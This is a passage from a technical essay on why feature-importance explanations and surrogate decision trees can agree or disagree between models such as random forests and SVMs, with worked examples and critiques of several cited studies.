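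The Trepan trees had fidelities from 85.7% to 95.9%. Two models with identical trees could still disagree on up to 28.6% of cases if both trees had the lowest fidelity, and up to 8.2% if both had the highest. To lower this limit to 2%, both surrogates need a fidelity of 99%, which may take a tree too large to read.

A tree can imitate a model perfectly on the data and still split on a feature the model doesn't use. With the two thermometers from earlier, a tree that splits on x2 matches the model f = x1 on every real row, and the software may choose between the columns by their order in the table. Querying the model on generated inputs can solve this problem. Trepan draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so the thermometers would disagree in many of its inputs, and only a split on x1 would match f on them. As with interventional SHAP, however, some of the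 inputs are impossible, and the tree may use splits to imitate the model there.

### Rules as written and rules as applied

An analyst can compare two surrogates by their text (the features, the thresholds and the order of the splits) or by their behavior (which inputs each rule covers and what it predicts for them). The two comparisons often give different results.

Suppose one tree splits on late payments and then, for applicants who have them, on high debt. Another splits in the reverse order. Both predict default for applicants with both problems and repayment for everyone else, so they are the same function. Guidotti and colleagues mention that some trees within a forest also divide the inputs identically despite having different layouts.

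Very small changes in the labels can determine which layout appears. In an invented example, a model labels 100 applicants. It predicts default for 38 of the 40 with both late payments and high debt, 4 of the 20 with only late payments, 3 of the 20 with only high debt, and none of the 20 with neither. A tree algorithm that minimizes Gini impurity splits on late payments first. A second model gives the same labels, except that it predicts default for only 2 of the 20 applicants with only late payments. The algorithm then splits on high debt first.

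| Labels from | Drop in impurity, late payments | Drop in impurity, high debt | First split | Prediction of the finished tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.188 | 0.163 | Late payments | Default if both |
| Second model | 0.168 | 0.193 | High debt | Default if both |

Changing two of the 100 labels gave the tree a different first split but the same predictions. Breiman saw the same sensitivity in practice when he removed 2–3% of the data and his trees changed. If the trees that imitate a forest and an SVM have different first splits, this is therefore only weak evidence that the two models use the features differently, especially when the best two candidate splits have similar impurity drops. The analyst can check this by printing both drops.

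Rules with similar wording can also differ in their effects. Two trees may use the same features in the same order, with a debt threshold of 0.35 in one and 0.40 in the other. The trees can treat many people differently if a fifth of applicants fall between these values, but the thresholds are equivalent for this population if nobody does.

Some splits don't affect the predicted class. A tree may split on age because one group repays more reliably than the other, but predict repayment for both. Age then appears in the written rules although it never changes the tree's predictions. Merging such branches before listing the features removes these false entries.

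The simplest way to compare how two surrogates behave is to measure the share of new inputs on which they predict the same class. Bologna and Hayashi apply a similar idea to repeated training. They call rule extraction consistent if the rule sets it produces put samples in the same classes, however the rules are worded. To compare single rules, the analyst can divide the number of inputs that both rules cover by the number that at least one covers. If one rule that predicts default covers 120 applicants, another covers 130, and both cover 100 of the same applicants, the overlap is 100/150, or 0.67.

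These measures need the same baseline as importance rankings. Extracting a tree from each of the 10 forests and 10 SVMs in the resampling design shows how often trees from two models of the same type agree. Without that baseline, the agreement between a forest's tree and an SVM's tree means little.

### Twelve methods tested on forests

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 surrogate and rule extraction methods for random forests, ranging from linear regression to inTrees and SIRUS. The most representative tree method picks the tree in the forest that is most similar to the others on average. They also included an ordinary decision tree, trained on the true outcomes, as a reference for accuracy.

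The researchers ran 11 simulations 100 times each, three with categorical outcomes and eight with numerical ones. They also used 67 real or standard datasets with 10-fold cross-validation. They limited the size of the surrogates where the software allowed it and didn't tune the methods to each dataset. For each surrogate, they measured how closely it matched the forest's predictions and how far its variables differed from those in the forest's individual trees. In the simulations, they knew which variables affected the outcome.

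Models that closely matched the forest's predictions did not always use the same variables. One simulation used an exclusive-or rule, where the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. RuleFit, a weighted combination of rules and linear terms, came closest to the forest's predictions there but matched its variables poorly. In simulations with linear effects, linear regression also matched the predictions well but the variables poorly. In two of the regression simulations, however, the most representative tree matched the forest's variables best and its predictions worst.

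No method came first on everything. On the 28 regression datasets, SLIM, a tree with a small linear-type model in each leaf, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23. On the 39 classification datasets, inTrees had the best average rank for prediction similarity. The methods were not all ranked on the same tasks, because six of the 12 had no usable version for classification and others failed on some datasets.

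The measure of shared variables can mislead about which variables the forest relies on, because it counts every variable that the forest's trees split on, even the useless ones. When the forest averages 500 trees, a split on a useless variable may hardly affect the output. The most representative tree scored well partly because it is one of those trees, and in one simulation it used all 92 noise variables. A surrogate that left them out would score as less similar to the forest, but it could better show which features change the forest's predictions.

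An SVM has no splits to count, so this measure can't compare it with a forest. The analyst can instead compare the features each surrogate uses with the importance scores of the model it imitates. If the SVM's surrogate splits on age, but changing age barely affects the SVM's output, the split is an artifact of the surrogate.

### A control tree trained on the true labels

In the classification simulations, the reference tree and the tree trained on the forest's predictions had the two best average ranks for prediction similarity to the forest, even though the reference tree was built without those predictions. In one of the three simulations, which involved recognizing digits from a noisy display with irrelevant extra variables, the reference tree was closer to the forest than any surrogate was.

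This result comes from only three simulations, and in the regression simulations the reference tree generally matched the forest less closely than most surrogates did. But the result is easy to explain, because a forest that predicts well and a decent tree both mostly reproduce the pattern in the data, so they agree without either imitating the other. If the forest is right on 95% of rows, a tree that always gave the true class would have a fidelity of 95%.

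As a control, the analyst can train a third tree on the true labels of the same rows, with the same algorithm and size limit as the surrogates of the forest and the SVM. If all three trees make the same predictions, the rules may describe the data rather than anything particular to the models. The forest and the SVM may still follow those rules, but the match shows little more than that both models fit the data. The control also provides a baseline for fidelity, since a surrogate that matches 92% of the forest's predictions is only slightly better than a control tree that matches 91%.

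*NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rules from neural networks, includes a similar pair of trees among its baselines, one trained on the data and one on the network's labels. It also reports fidelity on the test rows that the network gets wrong. These rows are the most informative because a tree that predicted the true labels would disagree with the network on all of them.

On the heart disease data, Trepan's tree repeated about 90% of the network's mistakes. Craven and Shavlik did not report this figure, but it follows from their results. The tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of patients, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right about each of those patients. The network was 2.7 points more accurate, so it alone was right on 4.3% of patients and the tree alone was right on 1.6%. The network was wrong on 15.5% overall, so both were wrong on 13.9%.

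| Data | Network's accuracy | Trepan tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes repeated by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |

The heart disease tree clearly follows its network's predictions, including the wrong ones. The promoter tree, which predicts where genes are switched on, matched the true labels more often than it matched its network's predictions, so its rules probably describe promoters better than they describe the network. The last column still needs a control, because some patients are hard for any method to classify, and a tree trained on the true labels would also share some of the network's mistakes.

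A control tree may also differ from the surrogates because true labels contain noise. A model's predictions are usually smoother, so trees trained on them may resemble each other for that reason alone. On the protein-coding data, a conventional algorithm trained on the true labels grew trees with 155 internal nodes on average, though unlike Trepan it was not limited to 15. Training several control trees on different resamples shows how much they vary. If the surrogates of the forest and the SVM agree no more than two control trees do, their agreement is unremarkable.

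### A tree for the disagreements

Separate surrogates are an indirect way to study differences between models, since each one uses most of its splits to capture what the models have in common. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) models the disagreement directly. Its method, DeltaXplainer, labels each row 1 if two classifiers predict different classes and 0 otherwise. It trains a single decision tree on these labels, keeps the branches that predict disagreement, and rewrites each as a set of ranges, such as a salary above 170,825 and an education level between 7.17 and 9.17.

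The main setting is the smallest number of rows that a branch may contain. A low minimum allows many narrow rules, and a high one limits the tree to a few broad ones. Rida and colleagues measured the rules' precision and recall. Precision is the share of covered rows on which the models disagree, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules cover.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of random forests. They trained one forest on the first part of a dataset and the other on the whole dataset, after altering the second part. To alter it, they added random noise to some features, shuffled feature values, or shifted some features by a fixed amount. The results below are for data on electricity prices, with at least 1% of the rows in each branch.

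| Change to the data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Shuffled values | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30 |
| Fixed shift | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

After a fixed shift, the disagreements were close together, and a few rules covered most of them. After noise, they were few and scattered, and the rules missed three quarters of them. Accuracy was still 0.95 because disagreements were rare. When each branch had to contain at least 10% of the rows, the method found no rules for the noisy data. On one of the synthetic datasets, recall was only 0.12 even with a minimum of one row per branch.

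Rida and colleagues did not test models of different types. A forest and an SVM trained on the same rows probably disagree mostly near the boundary between the classes, where the differences may be thin and scattered, so the noise results could be more relevant. The method also labels the models' training data. Fresh rows are better for a forest and an SVM, because two models that both fit their training rows closely will agree more often on those rows than on new ones.

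The tree can also miss a concentrated difference. A branch predicts disagreement only if the models disagree on most of its rows. Suppose the forest and the SVM disagree on 5% of all applicants but on 40% of self-employed applicants with high debt. That is eight times the average rate, but the branch for this group still predicts agreement, so DeltaXplainer drops it. Listing the rate of disagreement in every branch would reveal this group.

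The tree also misses differences that don't change the predicted class, because its labels record only that class. An analyst could catch differences between the models' scores by fitting a regression tree to those differences. Even that tree would miss the difference between the two thermometer models, because their outputs are equal on every real row. When the tree does find a rule, the rule's features show where the models disagree but don't establish which features cause the disagreement. For example, a rule about high salaries may mark a region with little training data, where the forest and the SVM extrapolate differently from some other feature.

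## What disagreement between models shows

A forest and an SVM can rank features differently for five main reasons, some of which have nothing to do with how the two model types use the data. The analyst may have explained the models with different settings. The difference may be no larger than between any two training runs. Two features may carry the same information, or one model type may be unable to represent a pattern that the other can. Finally, the models may differ only on inputs that never occur. These causes are best checked in this order, because the early checks are quick and wrong settings would distort all the later ones.

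### Settings and ordinary variation

Software defaults can apply different explanation settings to two models without warning. According to the SHAP documentation, the tree explainer now uses the interventional variant if the analyst supplies background rows, and otherwise the path-dependent variant, which is the standard TreeSHAP described earlier. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) notes that the two can divide credit differently among correlated features. An analyst who accepts the defaults may therefore use the path-dependent variant for the forest and, through Kernel SHAP, the interventional one for the SVM.

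This may not matter much in practice. In simulations with 13 features, *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) found that the two variants' values were much closer to each other than to those of a third method. But the covariances between features were only 0 or 0.5, and stronger correlations allow larger differences.

To check whether the explanation settings cause the disagreement, the analyst can explain the forest twice, once with its original settings and once with those used for the SVM. If the forest's two rankings differ as much as the forest's and the SVM's do, the settings alone could account for the disagreement.

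The gap from the resampling design is the check for within-type variation. The remaining causes are worth investigating only if that gap is clearly above zero.

### Substitute features

When features are substitutes, two models can get the same information from different columns, as with the two thermometers. Models can handle substitutes differently even when they are of the same type. In the gene-data test by Chen and colleagues, interventional Shapley values recovered more of the true genes from an elastic net than from a Lasso. Both are linear models, but the elastic net spreads weight over correlated features. Comparing a forest with the elastic net could therefore give a different result from comparing it with the Lasso.

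The analyst can check this by scoring correlated features as a group, for example by grouping any two with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. The analyst then either shuffles all the columns in a group together, or adds up their SHAP values for each row and averages the absolute totals. Adding before taking absolute values accounts for features in a group that push a prediction in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

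In the invented scores below, salary and credit limit are substitutes that always push the prediction the same way.

| Feature | Score in the forest | Score in the SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Salary | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Credit limit | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Salary and credit limit together | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Salary ranks above age in the SVM but below it in the forest. The models agree when salary and credit limit are treated as one group, which ranks first in both.

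Grouping features by correlation misses some substitutes, such as a feature that can be worked out only from several others together. Predicting each feature from all the rest would find these. Grouping also shortens the rankings, which can change the agreement by itself. The analyst should therefore recalculate the within-type averages for the groups and try random groups of the same sizes. If random groups raise the agreement as much as the real ones, substitutes are probably not the cause.

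In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) used groups of this kind to compare six classifiers on data where each example can have several labels, such as a piece of music with several moods. On average, two classifiers gave different answers in 0.4% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the dataset. White tested whether classifiers choose different features more often when no single feature dominates, measuring dominance as the largest weight in a fitted linear surrogate divided by the average weight. In two datasets with correlated features, White counted two classifiers as agreeing if their top features were in the same group.

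Disagreement fell as dominance rose in all five datasets, but the link was significant in only two, with rank correlations of −0.57 and −0.55. The other three datasets had 12 labels or fewer in the test, too few to detect anything but a strong link. For one label in a set of emails, a single word dominated, and logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method all ranked that word first. For another label, the weight was spread over more than 600 words, and logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour method shared none of their top 20 words. However, White used each classifier's built-in scores, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in scoring.

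Simulated data give clearer evidence that correlation matters. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, made 81 datasets that varied in the number of features, the strength of the correlations, and the numbers of squared terms and interactions. For each dataset, they took ten of the best models of various types, all within three points of accuracy, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value.

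A feature's highest and lowest ranks across the ten models differed on average by about 10% of the number of features, which is two places in a list of 20. Some features varied far more, such as one in a single dataset that ranked first in one model and 11th of 20 in another. Of the four properties, only correlation significantly affected how well the models' explanations agreed. Stronger correlation lowered agreement slightly.

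Wang and colleagues also found that when the models' SHAP rankings agreed less with each other, they tended to match the true importance of the features less well, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. Label agreement barely predicted how well the rankings matched true importance, with a correlation of 0.09. When equally accurate models rank the features very differently, the data probably don't contain enough information to settle the ranking.

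### Limits of a model type

Some model types can't represent certain patterns, however much data they have. A linear model can't represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. It can't represent a curve either. If both the youngest and the oldest borrowers are likely to default, the best straight line relating age to default may be flat. A linear model would then give age no weight, while a forest might rank it first.

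To check whether the models' rankings differ because of what each model can represent, the analyst can make the models more alike and see whether the rankings move closer together. One way is to add squares and products of the features to the linear model, then explain its output in terms of the original features. Another is to restrict the other model. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, has a setting that limits which features can interact, and trees with only one split each can't represent interactions at all.

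The models' accuracy can also indicate how strong an interaction is. If an interaction matters a lot for prediction, a linear model should predict worse than a model that can represent it. If both predict equally well, the interaction is probably weak, or other terms in the linear model substitute for it.

A forest and a kernel SVM have no such fixed limits under the usual settings, because both can approximate almost any pattern with enough data. They still differ in what they learn easily from a small sample. A forest's trees can leave out a useless feature, but the most common kernel measures distance over all the features and has no setting that switches one off, so useless features may affect the SVM more. Training both on larger and larger samples is a reasonable check. If the rankings converge, the difference came from limited data rather than a permanent limit of either type.

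### Behaviour away from the data

Two models can agree on every realistic applicant and still differ on impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Permutation importance and interventional SHAP both create such applicants when features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey describe the objection that interventional Shapley values can, for this reason, give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

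The analyst can check for this by comparing the two models' probabilities on the real test rows and on the rows that the explainer creates. If the average difference is 0.03 on the real rows and 0.20 on the created ones, much of the disagreement may come from inputs that never occur. The analyst can then recalculate the scores with replacement values taken only from similar rows, and see whether the rankings move closer together. The new scores help locate the cause of the disagreement, but they can't replace the original scores because they can hide real differences, as they did with the thermometers.

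Whether a difference on unusual inputs matters depends on how people will use the models. It matters, for example, if the lender starts accepting a new kind of applicant.

### The Rashomon quartet

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example in which several of these causes occur together. They simulated 1,000 rows with three features and this outcome:

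y = sin((3x1 + x2)/5) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1/3. Each feature has a variance of 1, and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9. The formula doesn't contain x3.

Biecek and colleagues fitted four models, and each had an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains) of 0.729 on separate test data. Because of the noise, even a perfect model of this formula would reach only about 0.76, so all four are close to the maximum. To see how each model used the features, they plotted partial dependence profiles, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature is set to different values, each applied to every row.

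| Model | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Largest coefficient | Coefficient less than a third as large | Small negative coefficient, not significant |
| Decision tree | The only feature used | Not used | Not used |
| Random forest | About twice as strong as x2 or x3 | Positive effect | Positive effect |
| Neural network | As important as x2 | As important as x1 | Effect changes direction |

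The linear regression comes closest to the true weights, which are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0, because it estimates all three coefficients together. It can't represent the sine curve, but this adds little error because the curve is almost straight over the range that contains most of the rows.

The tree could be at most three splits deep, and the training algorithm chose the best split at each step. By itself, x1 accounts for 99% of the variance of 3x1 + x2, so the tree split only on x1. The forest also uses x3, because it is built using only a random group of features at a time, and some groups leave out x1. Although x3 isn't in the formula, by itself it accounts for 84% of the same variance, so it is a good substitute for x1.

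In the neural network, x1 and x2 are equally important, and the data provide little evidence against this. Replacing (3x1 + x2)/5 with (2x1 + 2x2)/5 typically changes the value by only about 0.09, much less than the noise. The network's odd curve for x3 may come from its predictions away from the data. Given x1 and x2, x3 has a standard deviation of only 0.38, so the ends of its profile depend on combinations of features that rarely occur. For correlated features, Biecek and colleagues suggest other plots, such as accumulated local effects, which measure the effect of small changes near real rows of data.

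Scoring the features as a group would remove most of the disagreement. All four models predict about equally well, so shuffling x1, x2 and x3 together would raise each model's squared error by about 0.67. The models depend on the group to the same extent but divide that dependence differently among the three features.

The example shows that such disagreement can happen, but not how often. Biecek and colleagues designed the data to produce it, and chose the random seeds and settings so that the four R² values matched. They also note that it is hard to get consistent results from neural networks. With only one model of each type, we can't tell which differences would remain after retraining.

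### A comparison on 24 datasets

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) tried to measure how often real models make the same prediction for different reasons. On each of 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice, Thackshanaramana B trained a logistic regression and four tree-based models: a random forest and three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). All five used default settings, and each experiment ran three times with different random seeds. On the roughly 68% of test rows where all five models predicted the same class, the study compared each pair of models' SHAP values using Spearman's rho, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

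The average rho was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 35.4% of all comparisons, rho was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. Among the tree-based models, rho was about 0.72 between two kinds of boosted trees and about 0.60 between boosted trees and the random forest. It was 0.40 between the forest and the logistic regression.

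Thackshanaramana B tested other linear models, including a linear SVM. The linear models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.83 and with the tree-based models at 0.39 to 0.47. Three of the six linear models were the same algorithm with different penalties, which probably raised the agreement among them. The study did not test kernel SVMs, which can represent curves and interactions, so its results may not apply to them.

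A separate comparison included neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rho | Share of comparisons with rho below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural network and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than with the other types. The square-root formula given earlier limits agreement between neural networks and tree-based models to about √(0.552 × 0.717) = 0.63, even if the two types ranked features the same way on average. Much of the low agreement between the two types therefore comes from variation among the neural networks. Thackshanaramana B calls this result a limitation of the study's explanation.

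The difference between tree-based and linear models appeared in 23 of the 24 datasets, so its direction is well supported. Its size and cause are much less certain. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy and the tree-based models 81.8% to 82.7%, so the models did not predict equally well. By the study's definition and code, rho also compares signed SHAP values, so it reflects the order from the feature that lowers a prediction most to the one that raises it most, which is not a ranking by importance.

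### Perfect agreement between identical models

Thackshanaramana B considers another experiment the strongest evidence. On 20 datasets, the study trained XGBoost models with different seeds and a logistic regression, all on the same rows. The XGBoost models agreed perfectly with each other (average rho of 1.000, with no variation), but XGBoost and the logistic regression had a rho of only 0.369. Thackshanaramana B concluded that the whole gap was due to the type of model.

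But XGBoost's default settings include no random sampling. Its documentation gives a default of 1 for both the share of rows and the share of features used, meaning all of them, so retraining with a new seed produces the same model. As with a standard SVM, comparing these identical models can't measure ordinary variation.

A fair baseline would come from retraining on new samples of the rows. If retrained models agreed about as well here as in Balfaqih and Arief's freight study, the gap would be about 0.4 instead of 0.63. That would still be large, but the actual gap would have to be measured.

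### Different SHAP variants

The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. It doesn't mention giving TreeSHAP background rows. Without them, the software uses the path-dependent variant, so every comparison between a tree-based model and the logistic regression may also have been a comparison between two variants of SHAP.

The explained outputs may also have differed. By default, the software explains the log-odds of an XGBoost classifier, but a forest's raw output is usually a probability. The study doesn't report which outputs it used. Thackshanaramana B attributes the difference between the forest and the boosted trees to how the algorithms combine their trees, but a mismatch in outputs could account for some of it.

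Sampling noise is a less likely cause of the disagreement. When Thackshanaramana B repeated Kernel SHAP on the same input, the variance was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But repeating the same method can't reveal a difference between two methods.

The study also applied LIME to five of the datasets, using the same method for every type of model. Agreement was 0.658 among tree-based models and 0.580 between them and the logistic regression. This gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the 0.261 found with SHAP on all 24 datasets. Thackshanaramana B argues that the gap is smaller because LIME describes every model with a linear surrogate, which hides some of the differences between types. That is plausible, but a mismatch between SHAP variants would also make the gap larger with SHAP than with LIME. Applying interventional SHAP to all five models, for the same output and background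 rows, would show which explanation is right.

### The interaction argument

Thackshanaramana B attributes the gap to interactions. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value doesn't depend on the values of the other features. If income matters more for applicants with high debt, a tree-based model can give income a large score for one applicant and a small score for another with the same income. This can change how the features rank for some applicants.

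This part of the argument is sound. The study then presents a proof that the gap cannot disappear, even with unlimited data, if the true pattern contains an interaction. According to the study, the gap is zero if there are no interactions.

The proof has a serious flaw. One step relies on the claim that if two tree-based models give the same labels, their SHAP values must converge as the data grow. But two models can give the same labels and still be different functions, as an example from the appendix by Biecek and colleagues shows. They fit two simple models to a curve between −1 and 1. The best straight line is about 1.27x, and the best step function is −0.73 below zero and 0.73 above it. The two have exactly the same squared error. If a positive output means "default", they also give the same label to every input except zero. Yet for x = 0.1, the line gives 0.13 and the step function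 gives 0.73.

The step in the proof would work if SHAP explained only the labels. But it doesn't depend on both models being tree-based, so it would also apply to a tree-based model and a linear model that give the same labels, and the gap between model types would disappear too. The step also assumes that SHAP values depend only on the function a model computes. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that this is false for path-dependent TreeSHAP.

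A gap can also occur without interactions, because a curve like the one for age can cause one by itself. Even with unlimited data, two types of model can rank features differently if one can represent patterns that the other can't.

The study's evidence for the role of interactions is indirect, because it uses the number of features as a stand-in for interactions. Rho was below 0.5 in 61.4% of comparisons on a text dataset with 856 features, but in only 12.3% on a banknote dataset with four. However, most of the 856 features probably have scores near zero, and differences in how the models order them can lower rho even without interactions.

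Wang and colleagues varied the number of interactions directly and found no consistent effect on how well explanations agreed, although more interactions made the models give the same label less often. They used mainly flexible types of model, most of which can represent interactions, so this isn't a direct test of Thackshanaramana B's argument. But it suggests that correlated features are the more likely cause of disagreement when both models are flexible, as a forest and a kernel SVM are.

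### Income and sex in the Adult data

Thackshanaramana B shows why the disagreement matters using Adult, a census dataset for predicting income that isn't among the study's 24 listed datasets. Among 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction, the models' top three features differed for 99.5%. XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while the logistic regression ranked years of education, sex and age highest. Thackshanaramana B points out that a fairness auditor would notice sex in one explanation and not in the other.

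But the "relationship" column partly encodes sex, since its values include "Husband" and "Wife", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. XGBoost could therefore treat married men and women differently without using the sex column. An auditor who concluded that sex played no part because it wasn't among XGBoost's top three features could be badly wrong. A feature outside the top three can also affect predictions. It would be safer to score sex, relationship and marital status as a group, and to check whether the prediction changes when "Husband" becomes "Wife" and the sex column changes to match.

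The study doesn't say how it encoded categories, but the encoding may also have affected the result. XGBoost's top three features are all categories with no natural order, while the logistic regression's are all numbers or have only two values. This would be expected if the study replaced each category with an arbitrary number, such as 1 for divorced and 2 for married. Trees can separate such numbers with a few splits, but a linear model has to treat them as a scale. One could test this explanation by giving each category its own column in the logistic regression and then adding up the SHAP values of each feature's columns.

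### The COMPAS example

Another example uses data on defendants assessed with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. All five models classified one defendant as high-risk. The study gives shares of importance for two of the models.

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 38% | 29% |
| Age | 24% | 42% |
| Charge degree | 18% | 8% |
| Juvenile felonies | 11% | Not listed |
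| Sex | 9% | 16% |
| Race | Not listed | 5% |

According to the study, rho between the two lists is 0.30, but the listed numbers give a higher value. For the four features that appear in both lists, each rank differs by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. With all six features, and zero for any missing from a list, the squared differences add up to 12 and rho is 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. Both values are above 0.5, so the pair would not count as substantial disagreement by the study's standard.

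The original calculation may have used signed SHAP values, which could give a lower figure, but the example doesn't show whether the values are positive or negative. Both models rank the same two features highest, but in opposite orders, so they disagree about the most important feature. This matters to a defendant who asks for the main reason.

### Two opposite rankings of the same features

Models can also agree on the most important feature when their average rho is low. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, the fibre-spinning study mentioned earlier, 21 models ranging from linear regression to neural networks and kernel SVMs predicted fibre diameter from four features in 96 experiments. Their average rho was 0.584, but all of them ranked solution concentration first.

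The moderate agreement in that figure comes from the models' agreement on concentration. They agreed on the order of the other three features no more than expected by chance. If every model had put concentration first and ordered the other three at random, the average rho would have been 0.60.

Even so, their rankings were not random. The averages and standard deviations that the study reports for each feature's rank imply the following counts.

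| Feature | Models ranking it second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Applied voltage | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to the collector | 2 | 15 | 4 |

Distance came third in 15 of the 21 models. In about half of those 15, flow rate came second and voltage last, and in the rest those two were swapped. An average over all pairs can't distinguish this split from random noise, so it helps to look at the individual rankings before averaging them.

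The cause of the split is unclear. Agreement was higher among tree-based models than between very different types, which suggests that model type is part of the cause. But the study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for the rest, and it did not retrain the models on new samples to measure how much explanations vary within a type. The models also differed in accuracy, with R² close to 0.9 for the best tree-based models and lower for the linear models and neural networks. An analyst could easily check the effect of the SHAP settings by calculating exact interventional SHAP values for all 21 models with the same background rows, since four features give only 16 sets of known features.

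## Why agreement is not enough, and how to test it

Even when a forest and an SVM rank the features identically, they may use the data in different ways, and the top features may not matter for the outcome. People tend to assume that similar rankings mean similar use of the data, and that the top features must matter because two different algorithms found them. Direct tests on the models can check whether they use the data in the same way, but checking whether the features matter usually requires new data.

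### Equal scores, different effects

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have late payments and, independently, half are over 40. The true risk of default is 0.40 with late payments and 0.10 without, at any age. The forest and the SVM were trained on different resamples, and each has learned a small, false effect of age from noise.

| Applicant | True risk | Forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, over 40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
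| Late payments, 40 or under | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| No late payments, over 40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| No late payments, 40 or under | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both models are off by 0.05 for every applicant, so they are equally accurate. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.25, the models also lead to the same decisions. In both models, the average absolute SHAP value is 0.15 for late payments and 0.05 for age, so the rankings are identical and the distance between the scores is zero. Yet the forest raises the predicted risk for older applicants and the SVM lowers it. If the lender set interest rates by predicted risk, a 50-year-old would pay more under one model than under the other.

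Signed SHAP values reveal this difference, because the sign for age is opposite for every applicant. They can still miss a difference in how models combine features. In the earlier example, one model predicts default for applicants with both late payments and high debt, and the other predicts it for applicants with at least one of these problems. For both models, SHAP gives a positive value to each problem an applicant has and a negative value to each one the applicant lacks. The signs therefore match for every applicant, even though the models make different predictions for half of them.

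### Differences that the explanation hides

An explanation reduces a function to a few numbers, so different functions can get the same explanation. LIME's weighted sum, for example, leaves out interactions between features. One warning sign of such an omission is a poor fit between LIME's linear model and the outputs of the model it explains.

Turning scores into ranks hides more of the differences between explanations, as the credit example showed. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out that measures based on ranks and signs cannot distinguish a linear model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 from one with 0.5 and 0.3.

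### Patterns that both models learn from the same data

Ribeiro and colleagues' SVM separated newsgroup posts partly by words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with the posts' subject. A forest trained on the same posts could easily have learned the same accidental pattern, and the two models' rankings would then have agreed.

Data leakage can also produce misleading agreement. If a hospital's table includes a treatment that begins only after a diagnosis, any accurate model that predicts the diagnosis will probably rank that column first. Agreement between model types may therefore be highest where the data are most flawed. Comparing models trained on that table can't expose the problem. The analyst has to find out when staff filled in each column, or test the models on data from another hospital.

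Models can also share a preference that the labels do not require. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image networks trained on data in which two features, such as shape and color, predicted the label equally well. In both AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50, color was the easiest feature to recover from the trained network, followed by shape and then texture. The same order appeared in untrained networks, so the networks probably favored whatever was easiest to extract. Their agreement is weak evidence of which feature is more useful for the task.

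### Association and cause

A pattern can hold in every hospital and still not be causal. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, both models may rank it highly as a predictor of death, but withholding it would not save anyone.

A feature can have a high importance score without being associated with the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two identical features, x1 and x2, and an outcome unrelated to either. All three variables have a variance of 1. The model predicts x1 − x2, which is zero on every row of the original data, so its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 raises the error to 3, which gives x1 an importance of 2.

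They saw the same thing in a fitted model. They simulated 10,000 rows and trained a linear model with interactions and a random forest, which explained 99.7% and 99.4% of the test variance. Two features, x1 and x2, were nearly identical to each other but unrelated to the outcome. The linear model contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which almost cancels out on real rows. Shuffling x1 breaks the cancellation. This term alone then adds about 0.26 to the squared error, roughly 25 times the model's test error. The resulting score correctly reflects that the linear model responds to x1, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to learn about the outcome.

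The conditional version of permutation importance described earlier avoids this error. Ewald and colleagues show that if the conditional score is above zero, the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack, although it may not cause the outcome. This result holds for any model, provided the analyst can reproduce the real relationship between the features.

### What agreement does support

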